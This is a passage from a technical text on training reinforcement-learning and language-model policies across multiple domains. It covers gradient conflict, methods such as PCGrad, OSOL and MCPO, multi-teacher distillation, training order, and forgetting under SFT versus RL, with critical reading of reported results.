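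According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained across widely different dynamics may also favour actions that are safe everywhere and act conservatively even on the nominal robot, the one with the expected parameters. In the toy problem, this corresponds to choosing S in a domain where L would give more reward. The book therefore recommends measuring the robot's important properties as accurately as practical and varying only what remains uncertain. *A Distributional Treatment of Real2Sim2Real for Object-Centric Agent Adaptation* (2025) takes this approach for a robot that handles flexible, rope-like objects, replacing a wide uniform distribution with a narrower one inferred from observations of the real object.

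Better sampling alone cannot resolve a hidden-domain conflict. In the toy problem, moving $q$ from 0.7 to 0.5 changes the best average action from L to S, which raises the return in B from 0 to 0.6 but lowers the return in A from 1 to 0.6. No choice of $q$ gives a return of 1 in both domains. The policy needs a label, a measurement or enough time to identify the domain before it can achieve that.

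## Conflicting updates between domains, and separate policies tied together

A domain label lets a policy act differently in each domain, but every update still changes the same parameters. Training a language model on programming problems can therefore change its answers to mathematics questions, even though the prompt makes the subject clear. To address this, some researchers keep a single policy and change how they combine updates from different domains, while others train several policies on different parts of the data and then tie or merge them.

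### When two gradients conflict

Let $g_d = \nabla_\theta R^d(\pi_\theta)$ be the gradient of the return in domain $d$. A small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient for domain B changes the return in domain A as follows:

$$R^A(\theta + \eta g_B) \approx R^A(\theta) + \eta\, g_A^\top g_B$$

The term $g_A^\top g_B$ is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. B's update also helps A if the inner product is positive, but harms A if it is negative, in which case the gradients conflict. Dividing the inner product by the product of the gradients' lengths gives their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for orthogonal gradients.

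Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients of its return in domains A and B are $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-2, 2)$. Their inner product is −2. Pooled training adds the gradients and moves the parameters along $(-1, 2)$. With a step size of $\eta = 0.01$, the return in B rises by about 0.06 and the return in A falls by about 0.01. A's return falls because B's gradient conflicts with A's and is almost three times as long.

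PCGrad, a method from 2020 whose name stands for "projecting conflicting gradients", removes the conflicting part before adding. If the inner product is negative, it replaces $g_A$ with

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A^\top g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B$$

and treats $g_B$ in the same way. In the example the projected gradients are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 2)$, which add up to $(0.5, 2.5)$. The return in A now rises by about 0.005, and the return in B rises by 0.04 instead of 0.06. With two domains, the projected update lowers neither return as long as the step is small. If the gradients are exactly opposite, however, both projections are zero and training stops.

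A language model consists of many modules, such as attention and feed-forward blocks, and two domains may conflict in some of them and agree in others. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that chat and mathematics often conflict during mixed training, much more in some modules than in others. Its method, MGS, therefore applies the projection to each module separately.

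### Harm without a visible conflict

Training on one domain can interfere with another even when their gradients do not appear to conflict. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on mathematics, programming, question answering and creative writing. During joint training, the cosine between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed near zero. But when they took a model trained on mathematics and then trained it on question answering, its mathematics accuracy dropped from 66.5 to 59.9 per cent.

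Part of the explanation is cancellation. Some modules had consistently opposed gradients and others had aligned ones, so the total came out near zero. The other part is curvature. Let $L_A$ be the training loss in domain A, $g$ its gradient, and $\delta$ the total parameter change from later training on B. Then

$$L_A(\theta + \delta) - L_A(\theta) = g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \bar H\, \delta$$

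where $\bar H$ is a weighted average of the curvature of $L_A$ along the path. Once training on A has converged, $g$ is close to zero, so the first term is small whatever B's update looks like. The second term need not be. For a loss of $50x^2 + 0.5y^2$ at its minimum, a move of 0.1 along $y$ costs 0.005, and the same move along $x$ costs 0.5.

Ding and colleagues tested this account by undoing part of the later training. They selected parts of the network that were active in both subjects and that question-answering training had changed a lot, in the opposite direction to the earlier mathematics training. Much of the lost mathematics accuracy came from changes to a small, identifiable part of the network. Restoring 9.8 per cent of the coordinates recovered 57 per cent of the loss and lowered question-answering performance by 0.13 points. Restoring 1.3 per cent recovered 20 per cent of the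 loss, while restoring a random selection of the same size made mathematics slightly worse.

Their direct measurements of curvature are less conclusive. At the mathematics checkpoint, the loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply along the selected direction as along random ones, but by the end of question-answering training the curvature along that direction had become negative. The formula uses the average curvature along the whole path, which they did not measure. All their results also come from single training runs.

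### OSOL: correcting for the previous update

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, also found that the cosine is a poor warning sign. In nine of 16 trials, the gradients of two domains pointed in broadly the same direction, and some of these trials still ended in substantial damage. They propose looking at consecutive updates instead. If one update lowers the log-probability of a token by 0.2 and the next raises it by 0.15, most of the first change has been undone. Lin and colleagues call this backtracking, and their method, OSOL, tries to reduce it:

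1. A schedule picks one focus domain for the step. Answers from that domain get a larger weight in the update, and answers from the other domains get a smaller one.
2. The current policy writes answers to prompts from all domains. For each token $a_i$ in the focus domain's answers, with preceding text $x_i$, OSOL measures how the previous update changed its log-probability: $u_i = \log \pi_k(a_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{k-1}(a_i \mid x_i)$.
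3. Tokens with a negative $u_i$ get a penalty $r_i \le 0$, which is largest for the tokens that lost the most. The standard deviation of the penalties is 3 per cent of that of the weighted advantages.
4. The weighted advantage plus $r_i$, limited to the range from −3 to 3, replaces the usual advantage in the clipped objective.

The penalty makes the policy less likely to raise a token's probability immediately after lowering it. It requires only the previous checkpoint and no second-order derivatives.

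The evidence for the premise is moderate. When a chat update followed a mathematics update in controlled pairs, the amount of backtracking correlated with later damage to mathematics at 0.40 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.69). The two gradient measures correlated with that damage at −0.19 and −0.22. But OSOL has to act before the next update, so it must predict which tokens will rebound. Its ranking of tokens had an area under the ROC curve of 0.567, where 0.5 is guessing. An estimate based on curvature scored 0.498, but when Lin and colleagues gave that estimate the optimiser's actual step, the gap narrowed to 0.557 against 0.549.

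Backtracking can also be desirable. If a chat update accidentally lowers the probability of a useful mathematics token, the next mathematics update should restore it. OSOL penalises that token like any other, because the penalty depends only on how far the log-probability fell.

In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on equal numbers of prompts from four domains. These are the scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

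| Domain | Original model | Mixed GRPO | OSOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.1 | 56.3 | 58.2 |
| Programming | 33.1 | 26.0 | 45.3 |
| Instruction following | 21.0 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Chat | 63.9 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Average | 42.8 | 43.0 | 48.2 |

Mixed GRPO improved chat and mathematics but made programming worse, so the average hardly changed. OSOL scored 5.2 points higher than Mixed GRPO, with about 90% of that gain coming from programming. MGS reached 45.6.

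On the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base, OSOL averaged 37.4 and mixed GRPO 35.1. Adding a small KL penalty to GRPO raised its average to 37.0, so this much simpler change gave most of the benefit. MGS averaged 32.7, below mixed GRPO. An ablation on this model suggests that OSOL is fragile. When Lin and colleagues kept the penalty but weighted all domains equally, the average dropped to 18.2, below the untrained model's 22.4. The focus schedule without the penalty reached 36.0.

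### MCPO: using helpful interactions as well as harmful ones

In *Harmony in Diversity*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that projection discards useful transfer by treating interaction between domains as harmful, since planning a proof and planning a program may draw on the same skill. When they measured five domains, the total interaction between prompts was close to zero because sizeable positive and negative inner products cancelled.

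Their method, MCPO, works with pieces of answers. It cuts each answer at the tokens where the policy was least certain what to write next. For two pieces $u$ and $v$ from different prompts, it estimates the inner product of their gradients, $\kappa_{uv} = g_u^\top g_v$. A positive value means that learning from $v$ also helps with $u$. For each piece $u$, MCPO keeps the strongest 20 per cent of the helpful partners from other domains, $P_u$, and the strongest 20 per cent of the competing ones, $N_u$. It then adds a contrastive loss to GRPO:

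$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \log \frac{\sum_{v \in P_u} e^{\kappa_{uv}/\tau}}{\sum_{v \in P_u \cup N_u} e^{\kappa_{uv}/\tau}}$$

Here $U$ is the set of pieces that have both helpful and competing partners, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates the two kinds. With one helpful partner at $\kappa/\tau = 1$ and one competing partner at $-1$, the loss is 0.13. With both values near zero, it is about 0.69. A second loss of the same form compares pieces from different prompts within one domain.

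MCPO is not designed to remove conflict, since its loss falls both when helpful pieces become better aligned and when competing pieces become more opposed. By the first-order formula, stronger opposition should increase the harm that one domain's updates do to another. Yu and colleagues argue that keeping competing patterns apart preserves variety in the policy's answers. The policy did stay more random during training than under DAPO, but the case for MCPO rests mainly on its results.

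Those results are good. Yu and colleagues trained on 20,000 prompts and averaged three runs. Over ten tests, adding MCPO to mixed GRPO raised the mean from 48.7 to 52.4 for Qwen3-4B and from 51.4 to 55.1 for Qwen3-8B. They also compared mixed training with a separate model for each domain, using DAPO on Qwen3-8B:

| Domain | Mixed DAPO | Separate DAPO models | DAPO with MCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.54 | 64.66 | 65.14 |
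| Programming | 29.89 | 34.76 | 35.64 |
| Science | 43.08 | 43.65 | 45.16 |
| Tool use | 56.42 | 61.80 | 61.02 |
| Safety | 71.29 | 71.45 | 73.88 |
| Mean of ten tests | 52.66 | 55.53 | 56.58 |

The improvement over mixed DAPO is large compared with the variation between runs, which was below one point for both methods. The lead of about one point over separate models is much less certain. The method also needs more computation as answers get longer and batches get larger, because it must score more pairs, and in practice it uses compressed approximations of the gradients.

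### Sampling the domains that help the others

Inner products can also guide the choice of training data. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that some domains transfer much better than others. In its experiments, training on questions about tables raised accuracy in simulation (predicting what a program does) by 14.6 points, while training on the same amount of mathematics raised it by 5.0.

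Their Transfer-Aware Curriculum draws each batch from one domain and favours domains with a high score:

$$S_m = \beta\,\hat L_m + (1-\beta)\,T_m, \qquad \beta = 0.2$$

The first term, $\hat L_m$, is the standardised average size of the advantages in domain $m$. It is low when many of the domain's prompts are zero-gradient. The second, $T_m$, is the average cosine similarity between recent gradients from domain $m$ and those from the other domains, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Rarely sampled domains get a bonus, so that an early low score does not exclude them permanently.

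Across 14 tests in six domains, the curriculum raised mean accuracy from 31.8 per cent under uniform sampling to 33.9 for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 29.2 to 31.3 for Llama3.2-3B. With only the first term, the two models scored 32.1 and 28.5. That version used about half of its steps on science questions, which had large advantages early on, whereas the full curriculum shifted towards tables. When the training pools were unequal in size, the full curriculum scored 32.7 and random sampling scored 30.8.

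Mathematics and programming had the least aligned gradients, so the curriculum sampled them less. The curriculum still gave higher accuracy than uniform sampling on three of the four tests in these domains for Qwen and on all four for Llama. The cosine similarity between gradients did not predict this benefit, which suggests that updates can transfer over many steps in ways that comparing gradients at one moment does not capture.

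### An upper bound on interference

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* that reinforcement learning causes little interference. They compare it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and derive a bound for each.

For one prompt $x$ and answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$, let $S_k = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$ be the direction that makes answer $k$ more likely. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the GRPO gradient is

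$$g(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^G \hat A_k S_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^G \hat A_k\,(S_k - \bar S)$$

where $\bar S$ is the average of the $S_k$. The two forms are equal because the advantages in a rollout group add up to zero. Any direction shared by all the answers therefore drops out, and only the differences between answers matter. Zhu and colleagues assume that these differences are bounded on average in each task $i$:

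$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^G \|S_k - \bar S\|^2\Big] \le V_i^2$$

The squared advantages in a group average 1, or 0 if all rewards are equal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient for a prompt is then no longer than the root-mean-square difference between its answers. For prompts drawn independently from tasks $i$ and $j$, it follows that

$$\big|\mathbb{E}\big[g_i(x)^\top g_j(x')\big]\big| \le V_i V_j$$

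The corresponding bound for SFT is $M_i M_j$, where $M_i$ limits the length of the whole vector $S$ for the given answers, not just the differences. The measured lengths were about 0.01 for the differences under reinforcement learning and about 7 for the vectors under SFT.

The bound is correct, but it limits the size of the gradients, not the angle between them. By the same argument, a task's benefit from its own update is at most $V_i^2$. If $V_i = V_j = 0.01$, the interference and the benefit are both at most 0.0001. Gradients of $(0.01, 0)$ and $(-0.01, 0)$ satisfy the bound but cancel completely.

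Zhu and colleagues give a separate argument that the gradients are nearly orthogonal. They treat the differences $S_k - \bar S$ from two tasks as independent vectors with mean zero, which are almost always nearly orthogonal in a very high-dimensional space. But the gradient is the mean of these differences weighted by their advantages, so the weighted differences cannot have mean zero if the policy is learning. Drawing the prompts independently therefore does not determine the angle between the two average gradients.

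The claim of near-orthogonality therefore depends on how it is measured. Zhu and colleagues compared the total parameter changes from separate training runs on different tasks, and found cosines of about 0.00001 under reinforcement learning and between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value under SFT. But Ding and colleagues also found near-zero cosines in a model that later training damaged considerably.

Three comparisons of mixed reinforcement learning with separate training show how large the gap is in practice. The first column of scores averages each specialist's results in its own domain:

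| Comparison | Model | Separate | Mixed | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.1 | 62.2 | 2.4 (programming) |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 65.6 | 4.1 (programming) |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | 52.7 | 5.4 (tool use) |

These gaps are compatible with the bound, which applies only to the expected inner product at a single point in training. It leaves out curvature and any change that builds up over thousands of steps. It also doesn't cover other causes of uneven learning, such as gradients of unequal size, which Zhu and colleagues suggest as a reason for the smaller gains from mixed training. Mixing can even help, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where uniform sampling from all six domains beat training on any single domain, even on that domain's own tests, although the mixed run used more data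 in total.

If the updates are orthogonal, developers should be able to train a model on each task separately and add up the parameter changes. Zhu and colleagues tried this and report that the sum kept about 95 per cent of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 66 per cent for SFT. However, it kept only about half of their improvement over the 7-billion-parameter starting model: the specialists gained 6.5 points on average and the summed model gained 3.3. A short round of further training, on 5 per cent as much data, raised the gain to 8.0 points.

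### Specialists tied to a common policy

Distral, a method from 2017, links the policies while they train. Each task $i$ has its own policy $\pi_i$, and a KL penalty keeps it close to a common policy $\pi_0$. Leaving out a further term that rewards randomness, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \Big( R^i(\pi_i) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_i}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s))\big]\Big)$$

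The common policy learns from all the specialists, and each specialist benefits from what the others learned. Divide-and-conquer reinforcement learning uses a similar penalty, but splits the contexts of one task into non-overlapping groups and trains a policy on each.

The weight $\alpha$ determines how much the specialists may differ. In the earlier toy problem, action L earns a reward of 1 in domain A and 0 in domain B, R earns 0 in A and 1 in B, and S earns 0.6 in both. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the common policy in the best solution picks L and R half the time each, while the specialist for A picks L with probability 0.88. With $\alpha = 2$, all the policies choose S. The best solution switches to S at about $\alpha = 1.2$.

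A loose tie produces better specialists, which earn 0.88 in their own domains, but a worse common policy, which earns 0.5. It is suitable when the agent knows its domain at deployment and can use the matching specialist. If the domain is hidden and only the common policy is available, the tight tie is better because S earns 0.6 in every domain.

Ghosh and colleagues designed LEEP for contexts that are new at test time. Its structure resembles Distral's, but each policy trains on a random sample of the training levels instead of specialising in a different task. The levels are drawn with replacement, so the samples overlap. With 200 levels, each policy gets about 126 different ones on average, and any two policies share about 80. The policies' disagreement on a level roughly indicates how much the training data leave undetermined, which is the uncertainty the epistemic POMDP describes.

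Policy $i$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_i) = \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{RL}}(\pi_i) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_i}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big], \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_j \pi_j(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_j \pi_j(a' \mid s)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the PPO loss on that policy's own levels. After training, the agent uses the combined policy $\bar\pi$.

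Taking the maximum keeps an action likely even if only a minority of the policies favour it. Suppose three of four policies go left with probability 0.98 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.98. The average policy would go left 74 per cent of the time, whereas $\bar\pi$ goes left and right equally often. If the majority is wrong in an unfamiliar maze, the agent soon tries the other direction instead of repeating the mistake.

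Ghosh and colleagues justify the penalty with a lower bound. A single policy's return, averaged over the sampled sets of levels, is at least the average return of the separate policies minus a term that grows with the square root of their KL divergence from the single policy. The separate policies are therefore useful only if a single policy can imitate them all.

LEEP was tested with four policies and $\alpha = 1$ on four Procgen games where earlier work had found a large gap between training and test performance. Over five runs, LEEP had a clearly higher test return than PPO on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish it matched PPO, with less variation between runs. The gap between training and test return was smaller for LEEP than for PPO in all four games.

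Further tests on Maze and Heist examined LEEP's components separately. Four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and replacing the maximum with an average also reduced test return. Distral learned faster on the training levels but did not improve results on new ones. A KL penalty alone is thus not enough for generalisation, and the data each policy sees and the way the policies combine also matter. The games favour LEEP somewhat, since Ghosh and colleagues selected them for their large generalisation gaps.

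### Distilling specialists into one language model

Language-model developers now often train a specialist for each domain, without tying the specialists together, and combine them afterwards. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's output probabilities. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation uses one teacher per domain and trains the student on text that the student writes. The student therefore gets corrections in situations caused by its own mistakes, which it might never encounter if it only copied the teachers' answers.

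The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this procedure for a model with 309 billion parameters. Developers first fine-tune one model on all subjects. They then make copies and train most of them with reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematics, programming, web search and safety. Finally, the original model becomes the student. For each prompt $x$, the student writes an answer, and the teacher for that domain, $\pi_{d(x)}$, scores each token $y_t$:

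$$\hat A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{d(x)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 1.10, and the update makes the token more likely. Reversing the probabilities gives an advantage of −1.10, which makes the token less likely. On average, these updates reduce the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. The teacher scores every token, so even a prompt that produces no gradient in GRPO can provide a learning signal.

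After distillation, the student scored higher than the best teacher on eight of twelve tests and lower on four. On BrowseComp, a test of web search, it rose from 42.5 to 45.4, closing about a third of the gap to its teacher's 51.7. In creative writing it dropped from 90.1 to 86.2, even though the best teacher there was the student's own earlier version. These results do not support the report's statement that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains.

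*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the approach with its alternatives under controlled conditions, using Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. In each domain, a score of 0 matches the model before reinforcement learning and a score of 1 matches that domain's specialist.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.937 |
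| Mixed GRPO | 0.882 |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 0.857 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.824 |
| GRPO on one domain after another | 0.775 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.328 |

Distillation also gave the most even scores, between 0.91 and 0.95 in the three domains. But mixed GRPO was already fairly even, and the differences in raw accuracy are small. In software engineering, for example, distillation scored 50.4 per cent and mixed GRPO 48.8, a difference of eight tasks out of 500 in a test that Ma and colleagues ran only once.

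The student needed far fewer samples than mixed GRPO: about 25,000 for instruction following and 30,000 for software engineering, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. The student's counts exclude the specialists, which were each trained on 150,000 to 175,000 samples. The main practical advantage is that different teams can train specialists in parallel, and a failed run in one domain does not require restarting the others.

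This works only if the specialists stay close to the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with the much larger and stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student's score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 65.3 to 51.6 per cent. With a variant of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the score fell to 0.4 per cent. The initial KL divergence per token was about 0.19 with Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher and 0.04 with the specialist. Distral enforces closeness with a penalty, whereas these specialists are close to the student because they share its starting point.

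*No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found a milder form of the problem among teachers trained in different ways from the same model. The student did not learn some of their abilities. The paper proposes starting the student from a merge of the teachers' parameters and, during distillation, merging in more of the parameters from any teacher whose domain lags behind. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also merges five image-and-text specialists before distilling them.

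The method has spread quickly. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, covering areas from mathematics to safety. Only one teacher scores each answer, so the compute needed for scoring does not grow with the number of teachers.

Distillation can also damage abilities that no specialist covers, though on-policy training limits this. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter specialist teachers. On one set of domains, fine-tuning on the teachers' answers recovered 99.3 per cent of the teachers' performance but lowered scores on tests outside those domains by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation recovered only 73.3 per cent but lowered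 the outside scores by just 3.3 points. When the teachers were the same size as the student, both methods recovered more than 96 per cent on the same domains. To protect the remaining abilities, *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) keeps a frozen copy of the student's starting point as an additional teacher, an idea taken from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

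## Domains that arrive in sequence or drift over time

Developers cannot always train on all their domains at once. A company may want to add a subject to a language model already trained on others, and a robot's motors may wear down while it is still learning. The policy then trains only on current data, and each update can change its behaviour in situations it no longer encounters. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

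In mixed training, if an update for programming harms mathematics, later mathematics episodes push the parameters back. Sequential training loses this correction once the mathematics episodes stop, so the damage can build up.

The two-context problem from *Ray Interference*, with success rates $J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1+\theta_3)$ and $J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2-\theta_3)$, shows this on a small scale. Suppose $J_1$ has reached 0.9, $J_2$ is 0.5, and training continues on the second context alone. Each update raises $\theta_2$ and lowers the shared parameter $\theta_3$ by the same amount. $J_1$ falls to 0.75 by the time $J_2$ reaches 0.9, and to 0.47 by the time $J_2$ reaches 0.99. This loss was avoidable, because the policy could have reached 0.99 in both contexts by changing only $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

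Forgetting can occur even when tasks are compatible. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) showed this with three tasks in a simulated 3D world. A single network trained on all three at once did slightly better than three separate networks, each trained on one task, so the tasks were compatible. When the single network was trained on the tasks in turn, with the same total experience, its average reward over training was about 40 per cent lower.

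### How much the order matters

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, studied training order in a language model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on 5,000 problems from each of four domains: mathematics, science, logic (working out who is lying) and a mixture of puzzles. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for mathematics and science:

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
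|---|---|---|
| That domain only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

Forgetting explains only part of the difference. It accounts for the 12.9-point drop in science accuracy when mathematics followed, but mathematics accuracy also ended up 5 points lower than with mathematics training alone, even though mathematics came last. Prior science training must have made the model learn mathematics less well, which is odd because science training by itself raised mathematics accuracy by about 21 points. Logic showed a similar pattern, losing 5.1 points when science came afterwards and 7.6 when science came first.

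With three domains, there are six possible orders. The table compares the best and worst of them with mixed training:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |

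The paper reports a mean of 69.99 for the best sequence, but its three scores average 69.3. Mixed training scored highest on science and logic, and the best sequence scored highest on mathematics. When puzzles replaced logic, mixed training again scored highest on science and puzzles, and a sequence on mathematics.

These results come from one small model, and the published configuration lists a single random seed with no repeated runs. The main order effect is still unlikely to be due to chance. Across the twelve three-domain sequences, all six with mathematics before science scored higher in both subjects than all six with the reverse order. Science scores ranged from 35.9 to 39.4 when mathematics came before science, and from 26.3 to 32.4 when it came after. The sequences are not fully independent, since several start with the same stages. Differences of three or four points, such as the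 best sequence's lead over mixed training in mathematics, are much less certain. Mixed training's lead in logic is also doubtful, because the logic-only model scored 97.7 per cent in the training logs but 88.1 in the final evaluation. Yang and colleagues do not settle what causes the order effects.

Ramesh and colleagues also compared sequential and joint training, using easy, medium and hard versions of their Countdown, Zebra and ARC puzzles. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B for 240 steps on each kind of puzzle, in two different orders, with both GRPO and DAPO. Accuracy on earlier puzzles fell after training moved to the next kind, and the size of the drop depended on the order. The best sequential variant reached 41.1 per cent on its worst task, while joint training with their method, Multi-Task GRPO, reached 46.3 per cent.

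That comparison changes two things at once, because Multi-Task GRPO also gives more weight to weak tasks. It scored about 16 points higher than ordinary joint training with GRPO and about 6 points higher than with DAPO, which puts joint DAPO at about 40 per cent. The best sequence therefore roughly matched joint DAPO on this measure, but a developer has to find the right order first.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

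SFT usually trains a model on answers from another source, whereas reinforcement learning normally trains it on-policy, on answers the current model generated. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this difference affects forgetting. They trained many copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, then measured how well the copies retained unrelated abilities. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept these abilities almost intact, while the SFT models lost much more.

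Their explanation is that many different policies can solve the same task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the original. Suppose a model answers a question with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both B and C are right. Removing A and keeping the other two in proportion gives B a probability of 0.75 and C 0.25. The KL divergence of this policy from the original is 0.92. Fine-tuning on a dataset where the answer is always C leads to a divergence of 2.30, although both policies are always right.

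Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully correct policy, but the proof treats each update as a complete projection onto the set of correct policies. Ordinary gradient ascent on the log-probabilities in this example would instead move towards B alone, because the policy samples B more often and so reinforces it more. The B-only policy has a divergence of 1.20, which makes it much closer than the supervised policy, though not the closest correct one.

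In a small image-classification task, the trained model's divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. In the language models it explained 71 per cent. The strongest evidence for the account comes from another experiment on the image task, where Shenfeld and colleagues computed the set of correct labels closest to the original model's own answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the data mattered more than the algorithm.

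In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with larger models. The table shows their results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task, and "drop" is the average decline on other tasks, both in percentage points.

| Task in training | SFT: gain | SFT: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
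| General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most comparisons, so the penalty does not explain the result. Fine-tuning on the original model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it. Contrary to Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that divergence from the original model did not always predict forgetting.

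These experiments mostly add one task to a model. Longer sequences are a harder test, and the results conflict. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot policies that take images and instructions as input on 30 tasks in a row, and plain sequential reinforcement learning remained robust. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found substantial forgetting in Qwen3-VL-4B, a model for images and text. They argue that earlier studies used tasks that were too old or too narrow, so the model may already have known the material. Their own sequence consists of five recent datasets on medical images, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent:

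| Method | Right after each task | After all five tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of single tokens, and CPO is the paper's proposed method. Reinforcement learning lost fewer points than SFT in every row, but ordinary GRPO still lost almost 11, so reinforcement learning reduces forgetting without reliably preventing it.

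### A KL penalty to a reference model

The simplest way to hold behaviour steady is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before training:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The best policy for this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With right-or-wrong rewards, the penalty therefore limits how far the odds of a right answer can rise:

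$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Suppose the reference model gives the right answer 1 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy is right 99.6 per cent of the time. This falls to 60 per cent with $\beta = 0.2$ and to 7 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$. More training data cannot raise these limits. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Chen and colleagues tested, the odds of a right answer can grow by a factor of almost 500 million. Unsurprisingly, the penalty made little difference at that value.

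Developers can let the policy adapt further by periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, the limit in the example rises from 7 per cent to 36 after one replacement, 80 after two and 97 after three. But each replacement discards the older behaviour that the penalty was meant to protect. A fixed reference, however, predates all the new tasks, so in a long sequence it pulls the policy away from skills learned since.

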